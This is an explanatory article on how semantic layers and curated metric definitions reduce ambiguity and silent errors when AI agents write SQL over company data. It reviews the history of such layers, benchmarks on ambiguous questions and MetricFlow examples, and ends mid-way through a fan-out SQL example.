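# Semantic layers and curated metric definitions as a way to fix what data agents mean

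## What is a semantic layer, and what is it meant to prevent?

A semantic layer is a written set of definitions that sits between an organisation's data and whoever queries it. It specifies what business terms such as "revenue" or "active customer" mean and how the data tables relate to each other. Companies have used semantic layers since the 1990s to keep their reports consistent. Interest has grown again because companies now let AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, query their data directly. An agent that misreads a term can return a wrong number without anyone noticing.

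Take the question "What was revenue last month?" and a shop that received four orders that month.

| Order | Region | Amount | Shipped | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | $400 | yes | no |
| 2 | South | $370 | yes | no |
| 3 | North | $80 | yes | yes |
| 4 | South | $150 | no | no |

A shop takes $1,000 in orders, refunds $80 of that, and has not yet shipped another $150. If revenue means the value of orders placed, it is $1,000. If it means that value less refunds, it is $920. An accountant who also leaves out the unshipped orders would report $770. People in the same company can have good reasons for using any of these definitions.

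### From a question to a query

Most companies keep records like these in relational databases, which arrange data in tables of rows and columns. A database's schema lists its tables, the columns in each and the links between them. To get an answer out, somebody writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For a table that holds only last month's orders, the three readings of "revenue" look like this:

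```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;                       -- 1,000
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
  WHERE refunded = 'no';                              -- 920
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
  WHERE refunded = 'no' AND shipped = 'yes';          -- 770
```

All three run without an error.

In text-to-SQL, a model writes the query from a question in ordinary language. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, work through an easy case: a table of orders with columns for date, year and amount, and a question about how many orders customers placed in 2023. "How many" becomes SQL's counting function, and "in 2023" becomes a filter on the year column. They write the general task as

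Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S)

where q is the question, S is the schema and Q̂ is the query that the model rates as most probable given those two things. In the easy case q and S are enough, because every part of the question has an obvious counterpart in the table. With "revenue" they are not. The question contains no definition, and the schema contains columns called amount, shipped and refunded but nothing about which of them bear on revenue. A more capable model may guess better what companies usually mean by the word. It still cannot recover this company's convention unless it finds the convention somewhere else, in old reports or past queries for instance.

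Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) make the same point about real schemas in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. A schema lists the columns that exist, but not what they mean, which of several candidates is conventional for a given question, or which quirks of the data lead to plausible but wrong results. For example, a snapshot table records a balance again at each date, so adding up its rows counts the same money many times. The shop example supports the main point, since all three queries above are valid against one schema.

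### Metrics, dimensions, grain and silent errors

The basic unit of a semantic layer is the metric, a named business quantity with a fixed formula, filters and level of detail. *Democratizing Metrics at Airbnb* (Xie and Mao, 2022) gives the example of bookings_in_france. Its formula sums bookings, and its filter keeps only those where the country is France. A dimension is an attribute used to split or filter a metric. Splitting the shop's revenue net of refunds by region gives $400 for the North and $520 for the South.

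Grain is what one row of a table or result stands for. In the table above, one row is one order. Suppose the shop also keeps a table with one row per order line, meaning one product within an order, and that order 1 contained two products while the others contained one each. A query that joins the two tables and adds up the order amounts will count order 1's $400 twice, giving a total of $1,400 instead of $1,000. This repetition of rows is called fan-out. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), a paper on answering questions over company data, guards against it by stating each table's grain in words, such as "one row per repair order". Pillai, a data engineering architect at Cox Automotive, says a typical mistake is to count repair-order lines as if they were repair orders.

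A query that names a nonexistent column fails visibly, but the $1,400 looks exactly like a correct answer. So does the $1,000, even if the finance department wanted $770. These are silent errors, in which a query runs and returns a plausible number that answers the wrong question. Pillai considers them worse than crashes because the result looks authoritative. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI depends on the semantic layer* gives the example of a customer count, which might be the figure a company publishes, the one it tracks internally or the number of active accounts. A reader cannot tell which it is from the number alone.

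Instead of guessing, a system can refuse a request that its definitions don't cover, either by returning no answer or by asking for clarification. If a manager asks for customer lifetime value and the company has never approved a formula for it, a system that follows Pillai's rules will ask what the manager means, reject the metric or offer an approved one. It will not invent a formula. Refusals slow people down, and people will abandon a tool that refuses too often, but at least a person who receives one knows they don't have an answer yet.

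### From the "universe" to layers for AI agents

Concern about silent errors is much older than language models. Cambot and Liautaud (1996), in *Relational database access system using semantically dynamic objects*, a US patent that the French software company Business Objects applied for in the early 1990s, warned that a query with correct syntax does not always give reliable results. Their remedy was the "universe", a set of terms that a group of users would recognise from their daily work. A manager defined each term, such as Customer or Sales Revenue, together with the SQL behind it. Sales Revenue, for example, was calculated from columns in several tables. According to a 2003 court document in *Business Objects SA v. MicroStrategy*, a lawsuit over the patent, users who know neither SQL nor the database's structure pick familiar objects and conditions, and the software generates the query.

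Cambot and Liautaud designed the software to ask the user when it could not tell which link between two things was wanted, such as whether to link customers to items through orders or through loans. They let departments define terms differently. For a sales manager, they observed, "customer" may mean a person with a phone number, and for a financial officer a company with a bank reference, so each group got its own universe. That suited each group's daily work, but it left sales and finance free to count customers differently. The product still exists under SAP, whose *Data Acquisition with Web Intelligence* describes a universe as the semantic layer that maps everyday business terms to the data in the database.

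Around 2011 the programmer Lloyd Tabb began writing the language that became LookML, the basis of the reporting tool Looker. Tabb complained to BigDATAwire, in *Looker's Audacious Moonshot to Outgrow Oracle* (2017), that analysts who work in SQL rewrite each query from scratch. If a saved query contains its own revenue calculation, a later change to the company's definition does not update that calculation. In a LookML model, revenue is "declared in exactly one place". If the company decides that revenue is net of tax except in California, an analyst edits one line and every report uses the new definition.

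Google Cloud's current documentation, *What is LookML*, shows what such definitions look like. They are text files, which analysts usually keep under version control. The sample project includes a measure named total_amount, which adds up the amounts of all orders. On the shop's four orders it would return $1,000, since it has no filter for refunds or shipping. Everyone who used it would get the same number, but that number would be wrong if the company meant $770. A shared definition removes disagreement between reports, but whether it is the right definition depends on the people who wrote it.

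Some large companies built their own systems of this kind, outside any single reporting tool. According to Xie and Mao, by 2015 different teams at Airbnb reported different numbers, corrections to faulty tables did not reach the tables derived from them, and decision makers were losing trust in the data. Uber describes a similar problem, with several versions of the same quantity in circulation. Airbnb responded by building Minerva, a central repository, or metric store, where employees define a metric once and then use it in reports, analyses and experiments. In dbt Labs' podcast episode *Robert Chang on Scaling Metrics @ Airbnb*, Chang, a product manager at Airbnb, says that Minerva began in mid-2017 with one engineer working on it part time, grew to more than 12,000 metrics and 4,000 dimensions, and by 2020 was recognised by most people at the company as the single source of truth for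 metrics. This is a success story from someone who helped build the system, on a podcast from a company that sells a semantic layer, and it includes no measurement of how many errors Minerva prevented.

Chang also acknowledged that Airbnb had relied on a set of carefully checked core tables for five or six years before Minerva, and advised smaller companies to start with such tables. Building these tables is data modelling, the reorganisation of raw tables into clearer, better-named ones. It can reduce misreadings even without a semantic layer, so a fair test of semantic layers has to separate the effect of the definitions from that of tidier tables.

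Semantic layers built for AI came next. On August 14, 2024, the data-platform company Snowflake announced a preview of a text-to-SQL service that relies on a semantic model written by the customer (Snowflake, *Cortex Analyst*, 2024). Snowflake's current documentation, *Cortex Analyst*, explains that the model is needed because schemas lack knowledge such as business process definitions and how metrics are handled. Most of the model consists of metrics, dimensions and the relationships between tables, which would have been familiar to a Business Objects manager. Snowflake adds material for the language model to use, including descriptions, synonyms and sample questions with verified SQL.

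The extra material is there because a model now has to work out which metric the user means. A Business Objects user picked Sales Revenue from a list and knew what they had picked, whereas a Cortex Analyst user types a question. The model can choose the wrong metric even when every definition is correct.

People also used to catch many of the errors. According to TechTarget, human analysts knew the company well enough to choose the right definition and notice when a number looked wrong, whereas an agent works only from the definitions it receives or infers. Chris Child, a vice president at Snowflake, told the magazine that the company had trained its own models on years of customers' SQL, but they still answered real business questions poorly until they had access to semantic models. His account is anecdotal, since he gave no figures, and Snowflake sells the solution he describes.

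### Ontologies, glossaries and catalogues

Some authors use the term "semantic layer" more broadly than others. Lefebvre, Wixom and Legner (2026), in a briefing from a research centre at MIT, mean any system of technologies and techniques that maintains a consistent representation of data from various sources, in a form that humans and machines can interpret. According to *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy*, an MIT Sloan article about the briefing, such a layer can draw on data dictionaries, taxonomies and ontologies. Dave and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a formal mapping from business concepts to the physical schema. The narrower sense is more useful for judging agents, because it picks out the definitions that determine what a query computes.

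In computer science, an ontology is "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", as *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defines it. A conceptualization is the set of objects and relations that people assume to exist in some area of interest. The ontology names them, explains each name in human-readable text, and adds formal axioms that limit how programs may interpret and combine the terms. Gruber compares this with the conceptual schema of a database. The schema defines relations on data, meaning individual facts such as "the shop refunded order 3", while the ontology supplies the terms for general statements such as "every refund belongs to an order", from which software can draw conclusions. According to Gruber, a shared ontology guarantees that programs use terms consistently, but not that they can answer every question put in those terms,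 and it does not address how groups of people come to agree on the terms.

Talisman (2026) argues in *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers* that companies bet on semantic layers when they should have bet on ontologies. A semantic layer can hold the rule that revenue is the sum of completed orders, but that rule does not explain why revenue fell or which customers are at risk. An ontology represents what customers, orders and products are and how they relate. Talisman's example from medicine is SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology that lets software treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same condition and as a type of ischemic heart disease. The criticism is fair for questions about causes but weaker for "What was revenue last month?", because an ontology of customers and orders would not settle whether the answer is $1,000 or $770 until somebody added the formula.

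A business glossary is a list of terms with definitions in prose. An analyst can apply a good entry, such as "Revenue: the value of shipped orders, less refunds", but a database cannot run it. The boundary between glossaries and semantic layers is not strict. The semantic layer in Pillai's system contains a glossary with conventions for ambiguous terms, expressions of time and metrics that the company has not defined.

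A data catalogue is an inventory of the data a company holds, with descriptions that help people find the right table. Two analysts can find the same orders table in a catalogue and still write different queries against it. Airbnb had already built a catalogue, called Dataportal, by 2015, and Xie and Mao list it on the same slide as the complaint that teams were reporting different numbers. That is consistent with this reasoning, but one company's slide is weak evidence.

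Coginiti's *Semantic Layers, Agents, and the Coming Wave of FUD* (2026) distinguishes semantic layers from catalogues, documentation, prompts and ontologies. It argues that these describe meaning, while a semantic layer sits in the path of the query and shapes the SQL that runs. Coginiti sells a semantic layer, and its distinction is too sharp for language models, which can use a description when they write a query.

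Definitions reach an agent in three ways. The model can receive them as text, which it may or may not follow when it writes the SQL. In a compiled layer, such as the one in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), the model only picks metrics and dimensions, and fixed software writes the SQL. With a validator, as in Pillai's system, the model writes the SQL, and software checks it against the definitions and rejects any query that violates them.

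## How often are questions about data ambiguous, and do models notice?

Many questions about data have more than one reasonable reading, and models still miss a large share of the alternatives. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many questions employees ask are ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary use is unclear. The ambiguity can come from the wording of the question, the database or the conventions of the business, and a semantic layer can resolve only some of these cases.

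### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some questions are ambiguous in their wording. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, covers scope ambiguity, attachment ambiguity and vagueness. With scope ambiguity, it is unclear how a word such as "each" applies. "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for every gym or for the activities all the gyms share. With attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which words a phrase modifies. In "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", the condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors. A vague question uses a general term that covers several things in the database. A person who asks "Who issued CD Special?", about a savings product, may want the name of the bank, the branch or both.

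Other questions seem clear until someone looks at the database. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) gives examples from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Fresno is both a city and a county, so "Fresno schools" fits two columns. "The driver with the most points scored" also fits two columns named points, one with the points from each race and the other with a running total. The ambiguity can be worse in company databases. According to *BenchPress* (2025), several SQL queries can often answer the same question about MIT's data warehouse, partly because its tables overlap in meaning.

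Business conventions cause ambiguity even when the sentence is clear and the right columns are easy to find. "How many active customers do we have?" could count people who logged in this month, bought something in the past year or hold a current contract. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the GitHub issues opened in 2025, where a team may or may not include older issues reopened that year. The three readings of "revenue" in the shop example also depend on convention.

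Whether a question is ambiguous can depend on the database. Hu and colleagues point out that "New York" could mean the city or the state, but a question about it stops being ambiguous if the database has only a column for cities.

### How common is it?

In the broadest survey, *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) sampled up to 500 questions from each of 15 benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each one had a single interpretation. The model judged only a small fraction of them to be unambiguous. A human expert reviewed 148 of these judgements and agreed with 95% of them.

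But their standard was strict, because a question had to make sense to a system that did not yet know which data the person had in mind. "What is the average temperature?" fails because it names no place, though it would be clear to someone querying the records of one weather station. They acknowledge that people who query a known database can leave more unsaid, so their result probably overstates the problem inside a company. The questions also came from benchmarks rather than real users.

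*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) comes closer to company use. Experts from ten product areas of one company supplied 133 questions with correct queries, and 60% of the questions had more than one valid response. Some responses differed only in using equivalent tables or columns, which may well return the same number, so the 60% is not the share of questions that could mislead someone.

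Saparina and Lapata cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which ambiguity accounted for more than half of one text-to-SQL system's failures. Because that figure covers only failures, it does not show what share of all questions are ambiguous.

Some ambiguities are more serious than others. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* sorts 44 cases of ambiguity in BIRD, which comes with hints that settle some terms. Twenty concern the form of the output, such as whether to give a lap time in minutes and seconds or in milliseconds. A reader would usually notice that difference. The other 24 are more likely to produce errors that go unnoticed. Fifteen of these concern what to add up or filter, and nine concern which column, value or entity the question refers to.

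### Do models find the other readings?

In 2023 Bhaskar and colleagues published AmbiQT, one of the first large benchmarks for ambiguous questions. They took databases from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, and added redundant material: a second column with a similar name, a second table with overlapping columns, or a column of precomputed totals. Each question then has two correct queries, and a model should produce both. Saparina and Lapata object that the resulting databases are unrealistic. In one, for example, a "Scriptwriters" table duplicates a "Screenwriters" table. The objection is partly fair, though MIT's overlapping tables suggest that redundancy itself is fairly common.

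Saparina and Lapata instead used a language model to generate 846 small databases for AMBROSIA, in which the ambiguity would arise more naturally. The gym question, for example, needs a database where several gyms share at least one class. Human annotators then wrote ambiguous questions and explained each reading in plain language. The benchmark contains 1,277 ambiguous questions, about 1,000 of them in the test set.

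The main score is recall, the share of valid readings for which a model produces a correct query. In 2024 the best model, Llama 3 70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and 65% on unambiguous ones. It found every valid reading for only 2% of ambiguous questions. In questions with attachment ambiguity, where a condition could apply to one noun or to both, it applied the condition to both in 98% of the cases where it got at least one reading right.

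Models now do much better. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest AMBROSIA results. When asked to write a query for each interpretation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, covered all the valid readings of 59% of the questions. With the paper's own, more elaborate procedure, the figure was 76%. Neither number is comparable with the 2% from 2024, because 309 of the 440 test questions had only one reading to find.

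On ambiguous questions alone, Yin and colleagues report a recall of 46% for a large model given only a prompt, and 82% for IntentRL, which Saparina and Lapata trained on AMBROSIA's training questions. Both scores improve on 31%, but the higher one comes from a model trained on questions of the same type. Hu and colleagues found another sign that familiarity with AMBROSIA's patterns raises scores. When they gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the benchmark's types of ambiguity, its accuracy rose from 52% to 80%. The same kind of help raised accuracy only from 42% to 46% on their own benchmark, ARCS.

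On AmbiQT, Yin and colleagues report that IntentRL found both readings for 53% of questions and their own procedure did so for 44%. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) tested newer models on 155 AmbiQT questions, telling each model that the question was ambiguous and asking for up to four queries. They checked whether two queries differed by running both on the original database and again after swapping two values in it. The two reference queries gave different results for 53 of the 155 questions. Of these 53, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, found both readings for 31, and the smaller Doubao Lite for 27. The models would presumably do worse on ordinary requests, where nobody tells them that the question is ambiguous.

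ARCS is the most realistic of these tests because Hu and colleagues used six existing databases without changing them. A language model drafted questions, and the researchers kept those that seemed realistic and ambiguous. They wrote out every interpretation of each question and the SQL for it, which took about two and a half hours per question. The 101 questions produced 311 tasks. In each task, a second language model simulates the user and is given the intended interpretation. The system being tested may ask this simulated user for clarification before writing its query.

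| Model | Found every ambiguity and reading | Correct SQL when told the intended reading | Correct result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 75% | 52% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote better SQL than GPT-5 but found fewer of the ambiguities and scored lower overall. Evidently, a model that writes better queries does not always notice more ambiguities. But GPT-5 never produced exactly the right list of interpretations, because whenever it found all the real ambiguities, it also added spurious ones. A typical mistake among the models was to treat "year" as if it could mean any year, although the database had tables only for 2022 and 2023.

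Hu and colleagues also looked at which ambiguities three of the models overlooked. All three did poorly on ambiguities of computation, where a phrase could stand for different formulas or ways of aggregating. This suggests that models can't be relied on to ask what "revenue" means. Metric definitions address this type of ambiguity more directly than any other.

### Listing the readings before writing SQL

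A model that writes SQL immediately tends to use only its default interpretation of the question. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) therefore uses a three-step method that separates interpretation from query writing.

1. A language model lists the interpretations of the question in plain language. For "return the rating of each hotel", it might list the number of stars but overlook the guests' review scores.
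2. A second model, trained to spot omissions, reads the question and the list and adds what is missing, here the review scores and the option of showing both.
3. A text-to-SQL model writes a query for each interpretation, and a person can choose among the results.

To train the second model, the researchers ran the queries for the initial list and compared the results with those of the reference queries. When a reference result was missing, they trained the model to add the corresponding interpretation.

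On AMBROSIA, the method found every reading for 19% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 1% when a model wrote the queries directly. On AmbiQT, the figures were 53% and 12%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote its SQL, while the direct approach used only an 8-billion-parameter model. Still, listing the readings clearly helped on unfamiliar questions. The researchers also trained a model to write multiple queries directly. It found both readings for 63% of AmbiQT questions, whose patterns it had seen in training, but every reading for only 0.4% of the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA.

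Yin and colleagues add a check against the data. Their system first prompts a model for the most likely interpretation. It then shows the model that interpretation and prompts it for a different one that the wording also supports, repeating this until the model finds no more or reaches a limit of five. Finally, the system writes and runs a query for each interpretation and discards any interpretation whose query returns the same result as another's.

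One example is "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas". The query returns two rows if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. The system shows the user both results and asks which they meant. With access to the full database, it found every correct reading and no others for 49% of the 440 AMBROSIA questions, compared with 20% for IntentRL. It took about 40 seconds per question, and the researchers did not test whether people found its clarifying questions helpful.

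Discarding readings that give the same answer on today's data saves the user a needless question, but those readings may give different answers when the data changes. Liang and colleagues describe a company with $100 in completed orders and one pending order whose amount is missing. Since SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column, total revenue is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If someone later fills in $50 for the pending order, total revenue is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them. In their AmbiQT test, swapping two values made the readings give different answers in 424 of 1,206 cases.

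The shop has the same problem in a month without refunds, when revenue is the same before and after refunds. A system that compares query results would find no difference, and so no reason to ask which revenue the user meant. If it saved one of the two queries for a monthly report, the report could become wrong as soon as a customer returned something. A written definition avoids this because it specifies whether to subtract refunds before the results differ.

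### Asking the user

Instead of guessing, a model can ask a clarifying question. Liang and colleagues mention PRACTIQ, a 2025 dataset of conversations about ambiguous and unanswerable requests. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *BIRD-INTERACT*, with 900 tasks in which models can question a simulated user. They made clear questions ambiguous by replacing a precise phrase with a vague one, such as "elderly people", or by removing an entry from the knowledge base that comes with each database.

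In one example, the phrase "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other quantities. The annotators deleted the definition of AVS, so a model could not interpret "urgent care" without requesting clarification. This is much like querying a semantic layer after someone has removed a metric.

GPT-5 answered 14.5% of the initial questions correctly when it had to follow a fixed conversation format, and 29% when it could decide whether to ask the user, consult the documentation or try a query. Even in the freer setting, it solved only 16% of business analysis questions, compared with 58% of data management tasks such as changing records. These scores are for models from 2025, and today's models may do better.

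A model that asks good questions could still score this low, because many tasks also require long and difficult SQL. Huo and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 the clarification conversations that two other models had held with the user. GPT-5 then scored significantly higher, so at least part of its difficulty was in getting the right information. A later study, *Beyond Correctness* (2026), deals with the problem by keeping only the BIRD-Interact tasks that a model can solve once it has all the clarifications.

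The form of the clarifying question matters too. Hu and colleagues compared an open conversation with a panel of choices, where the user picks from listed meanings and sets any thresholds with a slider. With o4-mini, conversation led to a correct result in 44% of tasks and the panel in 42%. The panel required about half the effort, measured by how much text the simulated user had to read and write. When the simulated user would answer only one question, the accuracy of conversation fell to 32%. In a separate study, human participants also reported that the panel took less mental effort and was less frustrating.

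A system can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question by showing more than one answer. Hu and colleagues count a model as correct if it returns gross and net revenue side by side in one table. This works well for two readings, but a question with four independent ambiguities, each with two readings, would need sixteen results.

### What can a stored definition settle?

Dave and colleagues argue that translating arbitrary language into SQL is an ill-posed task, and that a semantic layer replaces it with the better-posed task of matching the question to an approved model of the data. How much this helps depends on where the ambiguity is.

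| Question | What is unclear | Can a stored definition settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many active customers do we have? | Business convention | Yes, once the company agrees on a meaning |
| Which driver scored the most points? | Two columns named points | Yes, by tying the metric to one column |
| How many Fresno schools are there? | City or county | Only by setting a default, since both are legitimate filters |
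| Who issued CD Special? | Bank, branch or both | Sometimes, for example by defining "issuer" as the branch |
| Which writers and editors have work-for-hire contracts? | Whether the condition covers the writers | No |
| What activities does each gym offer? | Separate lists or shared activities | No |

Definitions don't settle the last two rows because both readings use the same ones. Even if a company defines "writer", "editor" and "work-for-hire contract" perfectly, the contract condition could apply to one group or both. Only the person who asked can say which reading they meant, unless the context makes it obvious.

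ARCS itself uses stored conventions on a small scale. Hu and colleagues noticed that almost any question could raise doubts about rounding or how to treat ties, so they wrote one rule for each such matter and gave the rules to every model. This left only the ambiguities specific to individual questions. They compare the rules to a user's global settings.

Definitions can also make ambiguity easier to detect. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, describes an agent that looks up the words of a question in a semantic layer. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent goes ahead. "Revenue" matches two, so the agent asks the user to choose between the two approved metrics. It doesn't need to judge whether the word sounds ambiguous. However, the lookup can't detect a meaning that nobody has recorded, so if the layer contains only one revenue metric, the agent will use it every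 time.

A company-wide definition can hide a choice the user wanted to make. Suppose a shop defines revenue as the value of shipped orders less refunds. A sales manager who asks for last month's "revenue" to see how much customers ordered will get $770, although customers ordered $1,000 worth of goods. The system followed the company's definition, but the manager gets the wrong answer to their question with no warning.

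Gomm and colleagues argue that people sometimes leave a choice open on purpose, and that a system should then make a reasonable choice and disclose it so that the user can object. For example, someone who asks about the "relationship between" two quantities may be happy for the system to choose a suitable statistical measure. The same practice would help with metric definitions. If the answer is labelled "$770, shipped orders less refunds" instead of just "$770", the sales manager has a chance to notice the mismatch.

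### Has anyone tested a semantic layer on ambiguous questions?

The results above on AmbiQT, AMBROSIA, ARCS and BIRD-Interact compare models and clarification methods, but none compares the same model with and without a semantic layer. There is also little research on business conventions. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, whose authors work for the semantic-layer vendor Cube, notes that almost no peer-reviewed studies examine inconsistent metric definitions.

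The closest test is Lee's own. Lee, an independent researcher, built 400 tasks on two invented company databases and reserved 80 for the final test. For an ambiguous task, the correct response is a clarifying question that identifies the competing meanings. The agent with the lookup rule, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model, responded correctly to 4 of the 16 ambiguous test questions. A 32-billion-parameter model without the semantic layer answered all 16 without asking for clarification. The smaller model scored 3 when it received relevant definitions as text without the rules, but with only 16 questions, the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to be meaningful.

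The test has other weaknesses. Lee designed the databases, the questions, the semantic layer and the agent, and disclosed that some test material had influenced the agent's development. The agent's list of synonyms contained five phrases that together matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and none of the development questions. Lee removed the phrases before the final run but could not undo other decisions made with knowledge of the test.

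During development, Lee also tried letting the model choose a metric when a term matched several. This avoided a few unnecessary clarifications but led to many more unwarranted answers to ambiguous questions, so Lee switched the option off. Pillai reports that even in a system that checks SQL against approved definitions, the model must still judge whether a metric is undefined and whether to ask about it.

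All 16 test questions used concepts that the semantic layer did not define. Questions with a term, such as "revenue", that matched two approved metrics appeared only in the development and validation sets, so the final test never used the rule meant to catch them.

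## How does a metric definition become a query?

In a compiled layer, the model picks metrics and dimensions and software writes the SQL, so the same choice always produces the same query. The model can still choose wrongly, and the software can't answer questions the definitions don't cover.

### The parts of a definition

The example below defines the shop's net revenue for MetricFlow, the program that writes the SQL in dbt Labs' semantic layer. Net revenue here counts only orders that were shipped and not refunded, so last month's figure is $770. The example is written in YAML, in which indentation shows which settings belong together. Its syntax comes from dbt Labs' current documentation, mainly *Semantic models* and *Simple metrics*.

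```yaml
models:
  - name: orders
    semantic_model:
      enabled: true
    agg_time_dimension: ordered_at
    columns:
      - name: order_id
        entity:
          name: order
          type: primary
      - name: customer_id
        entity:
          name: customer
          type: foreign
      - name: ordered_at
        granularity: day
        dimension:
          type: time
      - name: region
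        dimension:
          type: categorical
      - name: shipped
        dimension:
          type: categorical
      - name: refunded
        dimension:
          type: categorical
    metrics:
      - name: net_revenue
        description: Value of shipped orders, leaving out refunded ones
        type: simple
        agg: sum
        expr: amount
        filter: "{{ Dimension('order__shipped') }} = 'yes' and
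                 {{ Dimension('order__refunded') }} = 'no'"
```

  - name: customers
    semantic_model:
      enabled: true
    columns:
      - name: customer_id
        entity:
          name: customer
          type: primary
      - name: segment
        dimension:
          type: categorical
```

An entity, in this vocabulary, is a thing such as an order or a customer whose key links tables together.

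| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| `models`, `name: orders` | Begin the description of the orders table |
| `semantic_model`, `enabled: true` | Make the table available to MetricFlow |
| `agg_time_dimension: ordered_at` | Assign each order to a period by the date on which the customer placed it |
| `columns` | Begins the list of keys and dimensions |
| `order_id`, `type: primary`, `name: order` | Declare that each order has exactly one row, which sets the table's grain |
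| `customer_id`, `type: foreign`, `name: customer` | Declare that one customer can appear in many rows, and provide the link to the customers table |
| `ordered_at`, `granularity: day`, `type: time` | Let users group orders by day or by a longer period |
| `region`, `shipped`, `refunded`, `type: categorical` | Let users split or filter by these columns |
| `metrics`, `name`, `description` | Name the metric and explain it in words |
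| `type: simple` | Marks a metric that comes straight from a table, not from other metrics |
| `agg: sum`, `expr: amount` | Add up the amount column |
| `filter` | Keeps only shipped orders without a refund |
| The `customers` block | Declares one row per customer and adds the customer's segment as a dimension |

Older definitions put the calculation in a separate block called a measure, which the metric referred to. dbt Labs' *Measures* marks this form as deprecated, and dbt Labs' *Migrate to the latest YAML spec* shows the simple metrics that replace it.

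MetricFlow lets users split a metric by any dimension it can reach through a safe join, so the file doesn't list the dimensions allowed for net revenue. Here, users can split net revenue by region, date or customer segment. If an analyst adds an industry dimension to the customers table, every metric on the orders table can use it.

Even this short definition contains decisions that an accountant might dispute. The filter removes the whole refunded order, so it can't account for a partial refund, such as $20 back on a $400 order. And if a customer orders in November and gets a refund in December, November's net revenue falls after the shop has reported it. The shop could instead define net revenue as a derived metric, which combines other metrics, and subtract a refunds metric dated by the day of the refund, so that the refund reduces December's figure. MetricFlow can calculate either version,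 but people have to decide which one they mean.

### From a request to SQL

Suppose a manager asks, "How much net revenue came from businesses last month, and how much from individuals?" Businesses placed orders 1 and 3, individuals placed orders 2 and 4, and all four orders date from November. The model reads the names and descriptions in the semantic layer and submits a selection. In substance, it looks like this:

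```
metric:    net_revenue
group by:  customer__segment
period:    1 November to 30 November
```

The name customer__segment combines an entity with one of its dimensions, which distinguishes it from a segment column in some other table. The software then does the rest:

1. It finds the metric in the orders table and the segment in the customers table.
2. It looks for a key that links the two. The customer entity is foreign in orders and primary in customers, so each order matches at most one customer and the join can't repeat an order.
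3. It combines the metric's own filter with the dates in the request.
4. It sets the grain of the result to one row per segment and adds up the amounts in each.
5. It writes the SQL for the company's database.

In simplified form, the query is:

```sql
SELECT customers.segment, SUM(orders.amount) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
LEFT JOIN customers
  ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.shipped = 'yes' AND orders.refunded = 'no'
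  AND orders.ordered_at >= '2026-11-01'
  AND orders.ordered_at <  '2026-12-01'
GROUP BY customers.segment;
```

The query returns $400 for businesses and $370 for individuals. According to dbt Labs' *Joins*, MetricFlow mostly uses left joins, which keep every row of the first table. An order without a matching customer would therefore appear under a blank segment instead of disappearing from the total.

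The model and the software can each contribute to a wrong answer, but in different ways.

| Step | Performed by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the metric | Model | It picks gross revenue instead of net revenue |
| Choose the dimensions | Model | It splits by region instead of segment |
| Set the dates and any extra filters | Model | It treats "last month" as the past 30 days |
| Find the join path | Software | Somebody declared a key incorrectly |
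| Apply the metric's filter | Software | The filter is wrong or out of date |
| Set the grain and write the SQL | Software | The compiler has a bug |
| Report the result in words | Model | It describes the $770 as total sales |

If the model picks gross revenue by mistake, the software still writes correct SQL for gross revenue. The manager receives $480 and $520, with no sign that they come from the wrong metric.

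Some compiled layers also let the model choose among approved join paths. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) uses an insurance database in which one table links people to policies as holders, selling agents or underwriters. When several approved paths fit a question, the software lists them and the model selects one. The model can't alter the path, but it can pick the wrong one. For example, "Maria's policies" could mean the policies Maria bought or the ones she sold, and the query for either would run without an error.

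### How does fan-out inflate a total?

A join can make a correct formula return the wrong total. Suppose order A is worth $100 and has two order lines, while order B is worth $50 and has one. A manager wants to know total revenue and the number of order lines. A query that joins the two tables first produces three rows:

| Order | Order amount | Line |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1 |
| A | $100 | 2 |
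| B | $50 | 1 |

The order amounts now add up to $250, although the two orders are worth $150. The line count of 3 is correct, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

To prevent this, the query can count the lines of each order before the join. The order-lines table then shrinks to one row per order, and the join has nothing to repeat:

| Order | Order amount | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 2 |
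| B | $50 | 1 |

The totals are now $150 and 3. In SQL, the two versions look like this:

```sql
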